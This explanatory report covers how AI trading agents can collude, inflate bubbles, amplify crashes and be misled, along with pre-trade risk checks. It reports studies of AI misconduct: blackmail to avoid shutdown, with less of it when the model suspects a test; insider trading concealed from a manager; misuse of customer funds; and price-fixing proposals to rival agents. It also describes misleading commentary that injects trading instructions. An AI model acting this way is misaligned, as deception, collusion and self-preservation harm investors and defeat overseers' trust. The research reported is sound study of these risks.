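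With little noise, Δ averaged about 0.75, meaning that the agents' profits were three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. This was only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel of two would gain just 12.5% in this market, on the numbers in the table. Each agent earned about 54 per period, and the investors who ignore news lost the combined 108. They would have lost most of that under competition too, since the 10% increase accounts for only about 10 of the 108.

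### Low noise: sharp price moves set off punishment

Economists worked out in the 1980s how a cartel can hold together when its members cannot see what the others do. Each member holds back from competing hard as long as prices look normal. If a price passes some threshold, everyone assumes that somebody has cheated and competes hard for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. Dou and colleagues found that their Q-learning agents had learned a very similar strategy, though such agents cannot reason about cheating.

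Early on, both agents acted largely at random, so aggressive orders scored well. As exploration faded, both settled on aggressive orders. Their profits fell, and so did the scores for aggressive trading in every state. In states that followed a moderate price move, those scores eventually dropped below the scores for restraint, and the agents began to hold back. Their restraint kept the next price move moderate, so these states kept recurring and the score for restraint kept rising. After a sharp price move, however, aggressive trading still had the best score. Any sharp move therefore led both agents to trade aggressively for a time, which worked as a punishment even though neither agent had a concept of punishing.

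Dou and colleagues then tested this explanation by disturbing the trained agents. When they added a random order about 0.25% as large as a typical speculator's order, nothing changed. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all produced a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one in the period after. The theory predicts this pattern, in which agents don't respond below a threshold and respond about equally strongly to anything above it. In another test, they forced one agent to trade more than it had learned to, and it earned more in that period at the other's expense. In the next period, both agents traded aggressively and lost money as a result.

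Removing the previous price from the agents' state reduced Δ to zero. This is strong evidence that the collusion depended on the agents' memory of prices rather than on some accident of the set-up. Making the agents value the future more also increased collusion when noise was low, as we would expect if the prospect of later losses deters cheating.

This route works only if each speculator can infer from prices what the other did, so it fails when random orders dominate price movements. It also fails, even when random orders have little effect on prices, if few investors ignore news. The market maker then focuses on working out the true value, and the speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing their information.

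### High noise: bad luck puts agents off aggressive trading

Collusion persisted even when prices became too noisy to monitor. Profits fell towards the competitive level as noise rose from low to moderate, then climbed again as it rose further. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* summarises this as collusion at low and high noise but not in between. In the working paper, however, profits stay above the competitive level throughout, so moderate noise reduced collusion but did not eliminate it.

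The trader from the first example shows how the second route works. In the calm state its score was 48.5 for aggressive trading and 50.1 for restraint. Suppose it explores an aggressive order again, and random buyers happen to push the price up against it. It loses 100 instead of earning 8. If the sharp state's best number is still 30, the new score is

0.9 × 48.5 + 0.1 × (−100 + 0.9 × 30) = 36.35

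An equally large stroke of good luck would have brought a profit of 116 and raised the score to 57.95, but that error would not have lasted as long. After good luck, aggressive trading has the highest score, so the trader repeats it, and each ordinary result pulls the score back towards its proper level. After bad luck, the trader avoids aggressive orders, so the low score stays in the table until a random choice tests them again, which may never happen as exploration fades.

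Large orders lose more than small ones when luck is bad, so this asymmetry affects them most. The agent discards aggressive strategies that would have been profitable, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. When both agents do this, they trade with restraint and earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues label this route "artificial stupidity" and the punishment route "artificial intelligence".

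When the researchers forced one agent to trade more in the noisy market, it again earned more at the other's expense, but this time the other agent carried on as before instead of retaliating. The deviating agent went back to its old orders in the next period because a single good result was not enough to correct its table.

Collusion that comes from over-pruning looks more fragile than collusion sustained by punishment, at least in a market that new firms can enter. A firm that tested larger orders in its own simulator would find a profit that rivals wouldn't punish it for taking, and taking it would make the market more competitive. Dou and colleagues reply in effect that over-pruning extends beyond one badly tuned algorithm, because it comes from exploitation, which all reinforcement learning relies on, and because it appeared across a broad range of learning and exploration rates. Those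 results show that it is robust within Q-learning, but they leave more advanced methods, which replace Q-learning's table with neural networks, to future work.

The two routes also need different remedies. Removing an agent's memory of prices would disrupt the first route, but Dou and colleagues warn that simpler agents may be more prone to the second.

### Whether to call it collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that to collude is to have a secret agreement, and the abstract of the Wharton working paper rules out agreement, communication and intent. By contrast, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, list price collusion among the "criminal behaviors" to which agentic AI can lead.

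Dou and colleagues define collusion by conduct instead. Agents collude if they earn more than they would by competing and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Over-pruning meets this definition, although Dou and colleagues accept that it might not count for earlier researchers, who reserved the word for arrangements backed by punishment. Brown's objection applies most strongly to over-pruning, because two agents that have each misjudged the same option hardly resemble conspirators. It applies less strongly to the punishment route, where each agent's restraint depends on how the other will respond.

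What the behaviour is called matters mainly for enforcement. American competition law focuses on communication or shared intent, so it largely misses both routes, much as the intent test for spoofing misses a decoy strategy that nobody chose. The name does not change the loss to other investors or the damage to the market. In the simulations, more collusion by either route came with lower liquidity and less accurate prices.

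### Agents that plan ahead

The agents in the first experiment did harm by trading too little, but *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second experiment in which speculators learned to trade too much. Their software had an added planning module, which let them anticipate how a trade would change the market they faced later. Goldstein describes the earlier agents as merely reactive by comparison.

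This market also contained trend-followers, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and some arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but had limited means. When good news arrived, the planning agents bought together and pushed the price above what the news justified. The trend-followers then bought too. The agents then coordinated their selling while the price came back down. In his talk slides, Goldstein (2026) calls this last stage a "crash-like reversal". The same pattern occurs in the opposite direction after bad news.

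In a hypothetical example, good news raises a share's true value from £10.00 to £10.50. The agents buy at an average of £10.25, so they would make 25p a share if the price stopped at £10.50. Instead, the price rises to £11.00, and they sell as it falls, at an average of £10.75, making 50p a share. The extra 25p comes from trend-followers, who paid an average of £10.75 for shares worth £10.50.

Dou gives two reasons why coordinating to inflate a bubble and sell to trend-followers is harder than jointly holding back. Once the price is far too high, each agent would gain by selling before the others, so a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer does. And if one agent doesn't do its share of the buying, no large bubble forms, so the others have little to withhold as punishment. The agents still found strategies that worked, without communicating, by using a more elaborate set of price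 triggers. The result depends on strong trend-following, because with few trend-followers the agents would have few buyers at the inflated price.

A human trader who planned such a scheme would be manipulating the market under almost any definition. But the agents placed only real orders, which they would let execute, so a rule against decoy orders would not cover them.

In some other studies, AI agents acted more rationally than people, which could make bubbles less likely, according to an opinion article carried by Advisor Perspectives in July 2026. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that isn't swept up in a bubble may still profit from investors who are. Whether it dampens or feeds the bubble depends on which is more profitable.

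### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Dou and colleagues call the first experiment a proof of concept. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated the study as a working paper without peer review. By July 2025, they say, the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise and resubmit it. There is no evidence from real trading because, as Goldstein points out, market data do not show which traders use which algorithms.

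If each period lasted one second of an American trading day, the fastest training session would have taken more than three years and the slowest about 8,500 years. Shorter periods would not help much, because the asset's true value becomes known at the end of each one, and no real market reveals that every millisecond. Agents are therefore unlikely to learn collusion from scratch in live trading the way these did.

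Agents could learn to collude in a simulator, where all 1,000 sessions of an experiment took up to six hours on 400 processor cores. Hedge funds already train execution software in simulated markets before using it. But the two agents in the experiment learned together, so each one's restraint was adapted to the other's responses. Agents that two firms trained in separate simulators would have different thresholds and responses. An agent that holds back loses money if its rival never learned to do the same. Collusion between real firms would probably require either further learning in the live market or very similar simulators.

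Dou and colleagues also varied the number of speculators from two to nine and found that excess profits shrank as the group grew, though when noise was low the decline began only at four. The result is therefore more worrying for narrow markets than for broad ones. A popular share has far more than nine informed traders, but a short-dated option in which a few quantitative funds specialise may not. The agents were also close copies of each other, although the researchers report some tests with unequal learning rates.

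Not every simplification exaggerates the danger. When Dou and colleagues gave the agents more information, such as a longer history of prices, collusion through punishment became stronger. The results also held when another Q-learning agent replaced the market maker. But the simulated market has no new firms drawn in by high profits and no order book in which to trade gradually, and either might eliminate a 10% gain over competition.

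Goldstein considers the experimental results quite credible as a guide to real markets. The traditional worry about experiments is that people may behave differently in a laboratory than in real life, but he argues that this hardly applies to AI agents because they "do not know the difference between the two".

The first half of Goldstein's argument is true of Q-learning agents, because an agent that observes only two values and a price has no way to record that it is in an experiment. But whether the results apply outside the laboratory also depends on how closely the laboratory resembles the outside, which the argument does not settle. The agent will look up the same row of its table in both places, and that row may be a poor guide to a market with different rivals.

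LLMs may behave differently when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put sixteen models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether it was in a test. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail about 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was being tested. This does not prove that the belief caused the difference, since the runs in which the model suspected a test may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that a clean test result may overstate how well such a model will behave once it handles real money.

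### LLM agents that know the rule

Researchers quoted by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) doubt that LLMs and Q-learners would react alike even to the same market rule. Their example is swing pricing, which makes investors who leave a fund bear the trading costs they cause. A Q-learner would have to learn the rule's effect through many losses, whereas an LLM can read the rule. An LLM may still break a rule it has read, and two early studies tested this in finance.

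Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, had GPT-4 manage a portfolio at an imaginary firm. The model's manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and the model's search for good trades had little success. A colleague then gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and in its private reasoning it often identified the tip as inside information. In most runs it bought the shares anyway, and it usually gave its manager another reason for the trade, such as market trends. Instructions that discouraged illegal trading made such trades less common but did not eliminate them.

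Nobody trained GPT-4 to trade on tips, and it had no table of past profits to draw on. The pressure came entirely from text. The pension fund's agent in the previous section placed decoys because its reward did not account for them, whereas GPT-4 had the relevant rule in its context and gave it less weight than the demand for results.

In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy asked a range of models to play the chief executive of a financial firm who could use customer assets to repay the company's debts. The title refers to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after doing something similar. The models differed widely in how readily they misused the funds. The researchers then changed one feature of the situation at a time, including the expected profit, the executive's attitude to risk and the strictness of regulation.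 The models' choices shifted in the directions economists would predict for people, though the size of the shift varied between models.

That is mildly encouraging for supervisors, since it suggests that penalties stated in a prompt can affect behaviour. It also means that if a model answers honestly in one version of the scenario, a bank can infer little about how it would answer in another version with more profit at stake.

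Both studies used models that have since been surpassed, so their failure rates can't be assumed to hold for current systems. Their central finding held up in Anthropic's 2025 experiments, which tested later models for a different kind of misconduct. Models from several developers acknowledged in their reasoning that an action was wrong and took it anyway, and direct instructions not to do so reduced the behaviour without ending it. These scenarios were contrived to leave the model few good options, so they show that such conduct can occur but not how often it would in ordinary work. There are few comparable public results on insider tips and customer funds for the leading models of 2026, and it is unknown how often those models would break the rules under the same pressure.

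### Price-fixing among LLM agents

LLM agents do not need the long training that makes Q-learning collusion seem remote. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products. In each round, each agent saw past prices, its own profits and notes it had written to itself, then chose a new price. The prompts did not mention collusion. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, whereas the fastest Q-learning sessions took about 20 million.

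Small differences in the wording of instructions had a large effect on prices. Agents told to focus on long-run profit charged more than agents whose instructions also included a reminder that a lower price wins more sales. A manager could write either version without thinking about collusion. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to concern about price wars in the agents' written plans. This concern is the LLM's counterpart to the punishment stored in a Q-table, but a reviewer can read the plans because they are in plain English.

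In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents act as sellers in a continuous auction. This is closer to a financial market than shops posting prices, because offers to buy and sell meet much as they do in an order book. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Their tendency to collude also varied between models and changed with pressure from authority figures and the presence of oversight. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a result for one model, or for one way of connecting agents, will apply to another.

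A more recent model went further with less prompting. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending-machine business against rival AI agents, had proposed common prices to its competitors and got them to raise theirs. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, and a model that thinks it is playing a game may be more ruthless than it would be with a real business. That would be the opposite of the pattern in the blackmail test. The instructions also came close to inviting misconduct, though a firm that tells an agent only to maximise profit comes fairly close to doing the same.

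The vending-machine case is easier for competition law than the Q-learning one. Agents that propose prices to each other in plain English leave a written offer and acceptance, the kind of evidence that investigators already look for in human cartels. Two Q-learners that learn to hold back from competing leave only their orders and Q-tables. Investigators can find written offers only if the agents need to communicate, and the GPT-4 pricing agents kept their prices high without exchanging messages.

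## How individually acceptable actions add up to market-wide harm

Collusion and bubble-riding depend on agents adapting to each other. Agents can also cause harm while ignoring each other, even if each one follows a sensible rule. For example, many investors sell part of their holdings when prices fall, to limit losses to what their clients can bear. One investor who does this barely affects the market. If enough of them do it, their sales push the price down further, and they all have to sell again under the same rule.

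### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose n agents hold the same share fund. Each sells $10 million of it for every 1% fall in the price, and each $10 million sold lowers the price by 0.05%. (These figures are invented.) Bad news then takes the price down by 1%. If there are 10 agents, they sell $100 million between them, which lowers the price by another 0.5%. They respond to that fall by selling $50 million, which lowers it by 0.25%, and so on. The total fall is

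1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

With n agents, each round of selling moves the price 0.05n times as far as the round before. As long as 0.05n is less than 1, the total fall is

1% ÷ (1 − 0.05n)

| Agents | After the news | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 18 | 1% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 11.0% | No finite limit |

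With 20 agents, each round of selling is as large as the last, so the selling never stops. But after one round, the markets with 18 and 20 agents look almost the same.

The harm an agent adds depends on how many other agents there are. The first agent raises the eventual fall from 1% to 1.05%, while the nineteenth, following the same rule, raises it from 10% to 20%. A firm that tests its agent alone in a simulator will measure the 1.05% fall and reasonably conclude that the agent is harmless.

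### Why a limit on each agent cannot detect the problem

Suppose every firm blocks any order above $10 million. Each agent's first order is exactly $10 million whether there are 10 agents or 100, and with 20 agents or fewer no later order is larger, so the limit blocks nothing in any row of the table. With 100 agents, the first round alone lowers the price by a further 5% before any order has exceeded the limit.

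A cap on total sales works better. With a limit of $50 million per agent per day, 10 agents never reach the cap, because each sells only $20 million in all. With 18 agents, the cap stops the fall at 5.5% instead of 10%, but with 100 agents it allows a fall of 26%. A cap can contain a spiral, but the right level depends on how many other agents follow similar rules and how much they hold, and no single firm can see either. A firm whose agent reaches its cap also can't tell from that alone whether the market is falling for ordinary reasons or because sales are triggering more sales.

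### Where the linear model stops applying

The formula can't be taken literally at 20 agents or more, because a price cannot fall below zero and agents eventually run out of things to sell. An agent that starts with $200 million of the fund has sold all of it after a 20% fall.

The formula also leaves out investors who buy when prices fall. If they buy $50 million for every 1% fall, they cancel out the sales of five agents, and the critical number rises from 20 to 25. A variety of strategies therefore makes a market more stable, so it matters whether AI agents use similar ones.

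Changes in liquidity can have the opposite effect. The formula assumes that $10 million of sales always moves the price by 0.05%, but market makers withdraw their offers when prices jump. If half of the offers disappear, the same sale moves the price roughly twice as far, and the critical number drops from 20 to 10. A market with 15 agents could then be stable in the morning and unstable in the afternoon, even if no agent joins or changes its rule. The formula is therefore more useful for finding the point at which a market stops absorbing shocks than for predicting how far prices will fall beyond it.

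### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The crash briefly erased nearly one trillion dollars, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The fullest official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. The trading programs involved followed fixed rules and were not AI agents in the modern sense.

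Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day. The steepest fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2.30 p.m. in New York, buy orders in the E-mini's order book had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from about $6 billion in the morning. If price impact rises in proportion as an order book thins, this drop more than halved the reactive selling the market could absorb.

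At 2.32 p.m., a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a fall. Its program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes. Some months earlier, the company had used a mixture of manual trading and several programs to make a sale of similar size, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

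High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within milliseconds and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, less than 5% of what the fund company wanted to sell. From about 2.41 p.m. they sold to reduce their holdings, competing with the fund company for the few remaining buyers. They also passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

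This rapid exchange inflated trading volume, which the fund company's program treated as a measure of how much the market could absorb. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, a rule to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume calls for about 900 sales in the next. If they pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 100,000, the rule calls for 9,000, even though no new buyer has arrived.

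By 2.45 p.m., offers to buy in the E-mini had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning level, and the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Arbitrageurs spread the fall to shares by buying the cheap futures and selling the corresponding shares. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The SEC and CFTC staff credited the pause with easing the pressure to sell and letting buyers return, though nobody can know what would have happened without it.

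Trading in individual shares broke down for a related reason. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop after an unusually large price move so that staff could check for errors. This was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped at once, some shares had almost no offers left except placeholder quotes. Market makers had posted these at absurd prices to meet their duty to quote. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

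### The dispute over what caused the crash

Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the exchange's records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these accounts kept to their usual pattern of trading as the price fell, despite unusual selling pressure. An overseer who compared each account with its own history would have had little reason to intervene.

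The finding also makes the crash an awkward example of human panic. People were certainly nervous that day, but the steepest part of the fall came from programs applying their usual rules. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) nevertheless lists the crash alongside the Dutch tulip mania as an example of the effects of human irrationality.

The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the emphasis on the fund company. It pointed out that the company's orders made up less than 9% of E-mini volume while the program ran, and that more than half of its contracts were sold after the price had begun to recover. Both facts are compatible with the official account. A seller with 9% of the volume can still account for a large share of the net selling if most of the other volume comes from intermediaries trading contracts back and forth.

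In 2015 American prosecutors alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his home near London, had also contributed to the crash. They accused him of spoofing the E-mini that day with sell orders worth as much as $200 million, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. His role in the crash remains doubtful. According to the prosecutors' timeline, he switched off his main spoofing program shortly before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the spoofing explanation in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, using detailed order-book data and a simulation. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the data were consistent with a large, badly executed sale in a fragile market.

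Looking for a single cause may be misguided. In a market with 19 of the invented agents, removing any one halves the fall, so one could blame each agent for half of it. The official explanation still seems the best supported, if it is read as a claim about the combination of a thin market, a very large order and the ordinary responses of other traders. Probably none of these would have been enough alone.

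### A cascade in the electricity grid

Electricity grids also rely on automatic protection that can make things worse for everyone else. At 12.33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a blackout that AI did not cause. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set out the sequence of events in a factual report that October.

Voltage on the Spanish grid had been rising. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage at their terminals gets too high, to protect their equipment. But generators can help hold voltage down, so when one disconnects, voltage may rise for the others. A group of generators near Granada disconnected first, followed within about twenty seconds by solar and wind farms in several other provinces. The grid then began to lose its connection with the rest of Europe. An emergency system automatically cut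 off some customers to rebalance supply and demand, but the grid still collapsed less than half a minute after the Granada disconnection.

Not every disconnection was blameless, since the panel found that the main grid near Granada was still within its permitted voltage range when the generators there disconnected. But even a generator that followed its protection settings correctly could have added to the voltage rise, much as trading firms that sensibly paused their systems in 2010 drained liquidity from the market. Grid engineers have an advantage over financial supervisors because they can require generators to disclose their protection settings and then simulate a cascade using known physics.

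### Why AI might calm small shocks and speed up large ones

Financial crises have usually taken days or weeks to develop, which gives authorities time to lend money or reassure investors. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) that AI could shorten this to minutes or hours, though they also expect it to calm smaller disturbances. Both predictions come from the choice every investment firm faces when prices drop, between holding on, perhaps buying more while prices are low, and trying to sell before everyone else does.

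Suppose a fund expects the following losses, as a share of its holdings (the figures are invented).

| | If other funds hold | If other funds sell |
|---|---|---|
| The fund sells | 1% | 10% |
| The fund holds | 0% | 20% |

Let p be the probability that the others will sell. The fund's expected loss, in percent, is 1 + 9p if it sells and 20p if it holds, so selling is better once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. After a small shock, every fund might put p at 3%, so they all hold and the price recovers. After a larger shock, every fund might put p at 15%, so they all sell and cause the fall each of them feared. In both cases, each fund has acted sensibly for its own clients.

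Human managers reach this decision at different times and often disagree about p. AI agents can reach it within seconds, and agents with similar data and training are likely to arrive at similar values of p. Small shocks are then less disruptive, since few agents sell out of confusion, but the agents may all sell at once after a large shock. Years of calm may make this danger both harder to see and more serious, because many firms estimate risk from recent price movements and so tend to take larger positions when markets are quiet.

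Bank runs can already be fast without AI. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a day and asked for about $100 billion more the next morning. AI agents that manage household savings could make ordinary deposits move similarly fast. These deposits have usually moved slowly because most people don't check interest rates or bank news every hour.

The argument is theoretical and depends on what buyers do. If bargain hunters reduced the loss in a general sell-off from 20% to 12% for a fund that holds and from 10% to 8% for a fund that sells, the threshold for selling would rise from 9% to 20%. Fast agents can be bargain hunters as well as sellers, and prices rebounded within minutes in 2010. The theory is most worrying when potential buyers are running the same analysis as the sellers.

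In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every system worked as intended. In the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the committee had already warned more generally that risks to stability can arise even where authorities manage the risks to each firm well. Business Quarter reports that the committee still considers the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions limited, so the 2026 warning mainly concerns what may happen as firms give agents more authority. The Bank is also studying AI portfolio managers in a simulated market through a collaboration called Project Logos.

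### Do LLM agents follow the crowd?

One experiment suggests that LLMs could make markets steadier. Hansen and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve system, used LLMs to repeat a laboratory study that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. Participants trade an asset whose true value they don't know. Each receives a private signal that makes a high or a low value more likely, and can see what others have done. A participant who ignores the signal and copies the others is herding. Herding can lead a whole group to misjudge the asset's value, because once a few people have copied each other, later participants see a strong trend that contains very little information.

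The economists gave four LLMs nearly the same instructions as the professionals had received. The LLMs made rational decisions, defined as those based on their private signal, 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. The professionals did so 46% to 51% of the time. Trades that disregarded the private signal because of what others had done made up 0% to 9% of the LLMs' decisions and about 20% of people's. When the LLMs disregarded their signal, they usually traded against the trend.

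The LLMs gave up some profit by trading this independently, because other people's trades partly reveal the private signals behind them. When Hansen and Lee told the LLMs how to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd when theory recommends it, though still reluctantly. Firms that use LLMs for trading would probably give them similar guidance, so the less herd-prone version may not be the one that reaches the market.

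The LLMs were also less logical than their scores suggest. The original signals had neutral colours. When the researchers instead used red for good news and green for bad, the LLMs made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions explained the colours. The newest of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact percentages.

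### Do LLM agents act alike without copying each other?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked whether LLMs make similar trades because they respond to information in similar ways. They gave seven LLMs the same 64 market scenarios, which varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They asked each model about each scenario five times and averaged its answers.

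Agreement about the size of the gap is useful, because buying an underpriced asset pushes its price towards the true value. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap and subtracted that response from its trades. They measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs matched more closely, whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' preferences between chatbots. Capability accounted for roughly half of the variation in how closely pairs matched.

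Their formula for the variance of the average remainder shows why a match matters:

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder, and ρ is the average correlation between agents' remainders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero because independent errors cancel out, but the second term stays the same.

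In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the lasting term was 0.010. With 100 agents, the variance would be about 0.0002 if they were independent, but about 0.0101 with the measured correlation. On these figures, even an unlimited number of such agents would be no steadier than about two independent ones. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

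The link with capability needs more testing. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the usual statistical tests overstate the certainty of the result. Random variation in a model's answers also lowers its measured correlation with other models. If more capable models answer more consistently, they could appear to agree more even if their reasoning is no more alike. Averaging five answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The remainder also isn't necessarily a mistake, because it includes reasonable responses to volatility or analysts' views.

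Pairs of models from the same company did not trade significantly more alike than pairs from different companies. If this result holds up, a supervisor could not rely on a mix of suppliers to make trading more varied. But the experiment had so few same-company pairs that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

These results are compatible with the finding that LLMs rarely herd. Suppose 100 agents read the same headline, draw the same conclusion and sell without looking at each other's trades. None of them has herded in Hansen and Lee's sense, yet their behaviour is perfectly correlated. Hansen and Lee say they leave aside the effects of shared models. Their experiment gives each trader a private signal, which guarantees some variety if the traders use it. Agents that read the same news through similar models may have almost no private information.

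### When many agents read the same false report

Correlated agents can help a market as long as their shared information is correct. Ross and colleagues showed this in a simulated market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They replaced random traders with LLM agents, which all used the same model within a run. As the share of LLM agents rose, the price followed the true value more closely. With only LLM agents trading, the average error ranged from 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively on the gap between the price and the true value, to 2.10 for the more cautious Claude Sonnet 4.6.

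*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, lists "poisoned data" as a system-wide risk, along with correlated models and common data sources. If many models draw on the same news service, one false report could affect all of them at once. The AFM also warns that models with similar targets can amplify each other's behaviour, even when each firm follows sound practices.

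In a further experiment, Ross and colleagues gave every agent market commentary in every round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. The benefit of LLM trading disappeared. With only LLM agents in the market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. When the commentary was harmless, every order by an LLM agent pushed the price towards the true value. With the misleading commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose orders pushed the price the wrong way more often than the right way.

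This was a severe test because all eight pieces of commentary agreed, all contained instructions to trade on the lower value, and no other source contradicted them. The experiment had no human comparison group, and people might well have been misled too. It also doesn't show that better models produce worse markets. Each run used only one model, and three models are too few to separate the effect of capability from other differences between them.

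Wang and Saxena recount how a fake press release about Emulex, an American technology company, wiped $2.2 billion off its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. When they gave the same release to three LLMs from 2026, all three sold their entire holding. Human traders in 2000 read the news at different times, and some never saw it, but agents connected to the same news feed may all react within seconds.

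### Agents that sell into a crash

A market may also be vulnerable when all the information is accurate. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash about as deep as the one in 2010, with no false reports, and added 400 agents driven by an LLM that tended to sell when prices fell. The agents deepened the crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Under the simple feedback formula, this means each 1% fall led to enough selling to lower prices by roughly another 0.5%.

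The number 400 doesn't apply directly to a real market, because the effect depends on how much each agent holds and how many others are willing to buy. For example, if the agent accounts at Robinhood are small and hold different shares, they may affect the market less than a few large funds. The simulated agents also shared one tendency, whereas real customers give their agents different instructions. The result shows that an LLM's ordinary trading habits could make a bad fall much worse, but not how likely this is today.

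The same study found that hard loss limits, enforced by software outside the LLM, removed the added damage, as did a mechanism that froze orders without waiting for the LLM to respond. This fits the invented example, where a cap on each agent's sales limited the fall without revealing how many other agents were selling. Wang and Saxena also checked seven academic trading systems with released code and found that none enforced a loss limit or a cap on holdings outside the LLM.

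## Limits built into an agent and placed around it

Training and written instructions work inside an agent by changing which orders it tries to send. Software outside the agent can block an order regardless of that training or those instructions. Outside limits are more dependable, but they can only test what a computer can measure before an order is sent, such as its price and size.

### One order and the checks around it

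Suppose the pension fund's agent bids for 200 shares at £10.05, one of the fifty small orders in its purchase. Before the bid leaves the firm, a separate program checks it against limits that the firm's risk staff chose (the numbers here are invented). The agent may trade only shares on an approved list. The bid must be within 2% of the last trade price, £10.01, so any price from £9.81 to £10.21 passes. Traders call this range a price collar. No order may exceed 1,000 shares or £15,000. The agent may send at most 100 messages a second, including order changes and cancellations. After 60 trades, the agent stops until a member of staff switches it back on, and it may never hold more than 12,000 shares.

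The bid for 200 shares passes every check. Five faulty orders would fare as follows.

| What goes wrong | What the agent sends | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A decimal point slips | A bid for 200 shares at £100.50 | The price collar |
| The agent confuses pounds with shares | A bid for 100,000 shares at £10.05 | The caps on order size and value |
| The agent picks the wrong company | A bid for 200 shares that are not on the approved list | The restriction on what it may trade |
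| The agent gets stuck in a loop | The same bid for 200 shares every 50 microseconds | The cap on repeated trades, after about 3 milliseconds and 12,000 shares |
| The agent learns to mislead other traders | An offer of 900 shares at £10.06, which it cancels after 300 milliseconds | Nothing |

The misleading offer passes the limits because its price and size are ordinary. The firm could tighten the limits enough to block most misleading offers, but that would also block the fund's genuine orders.

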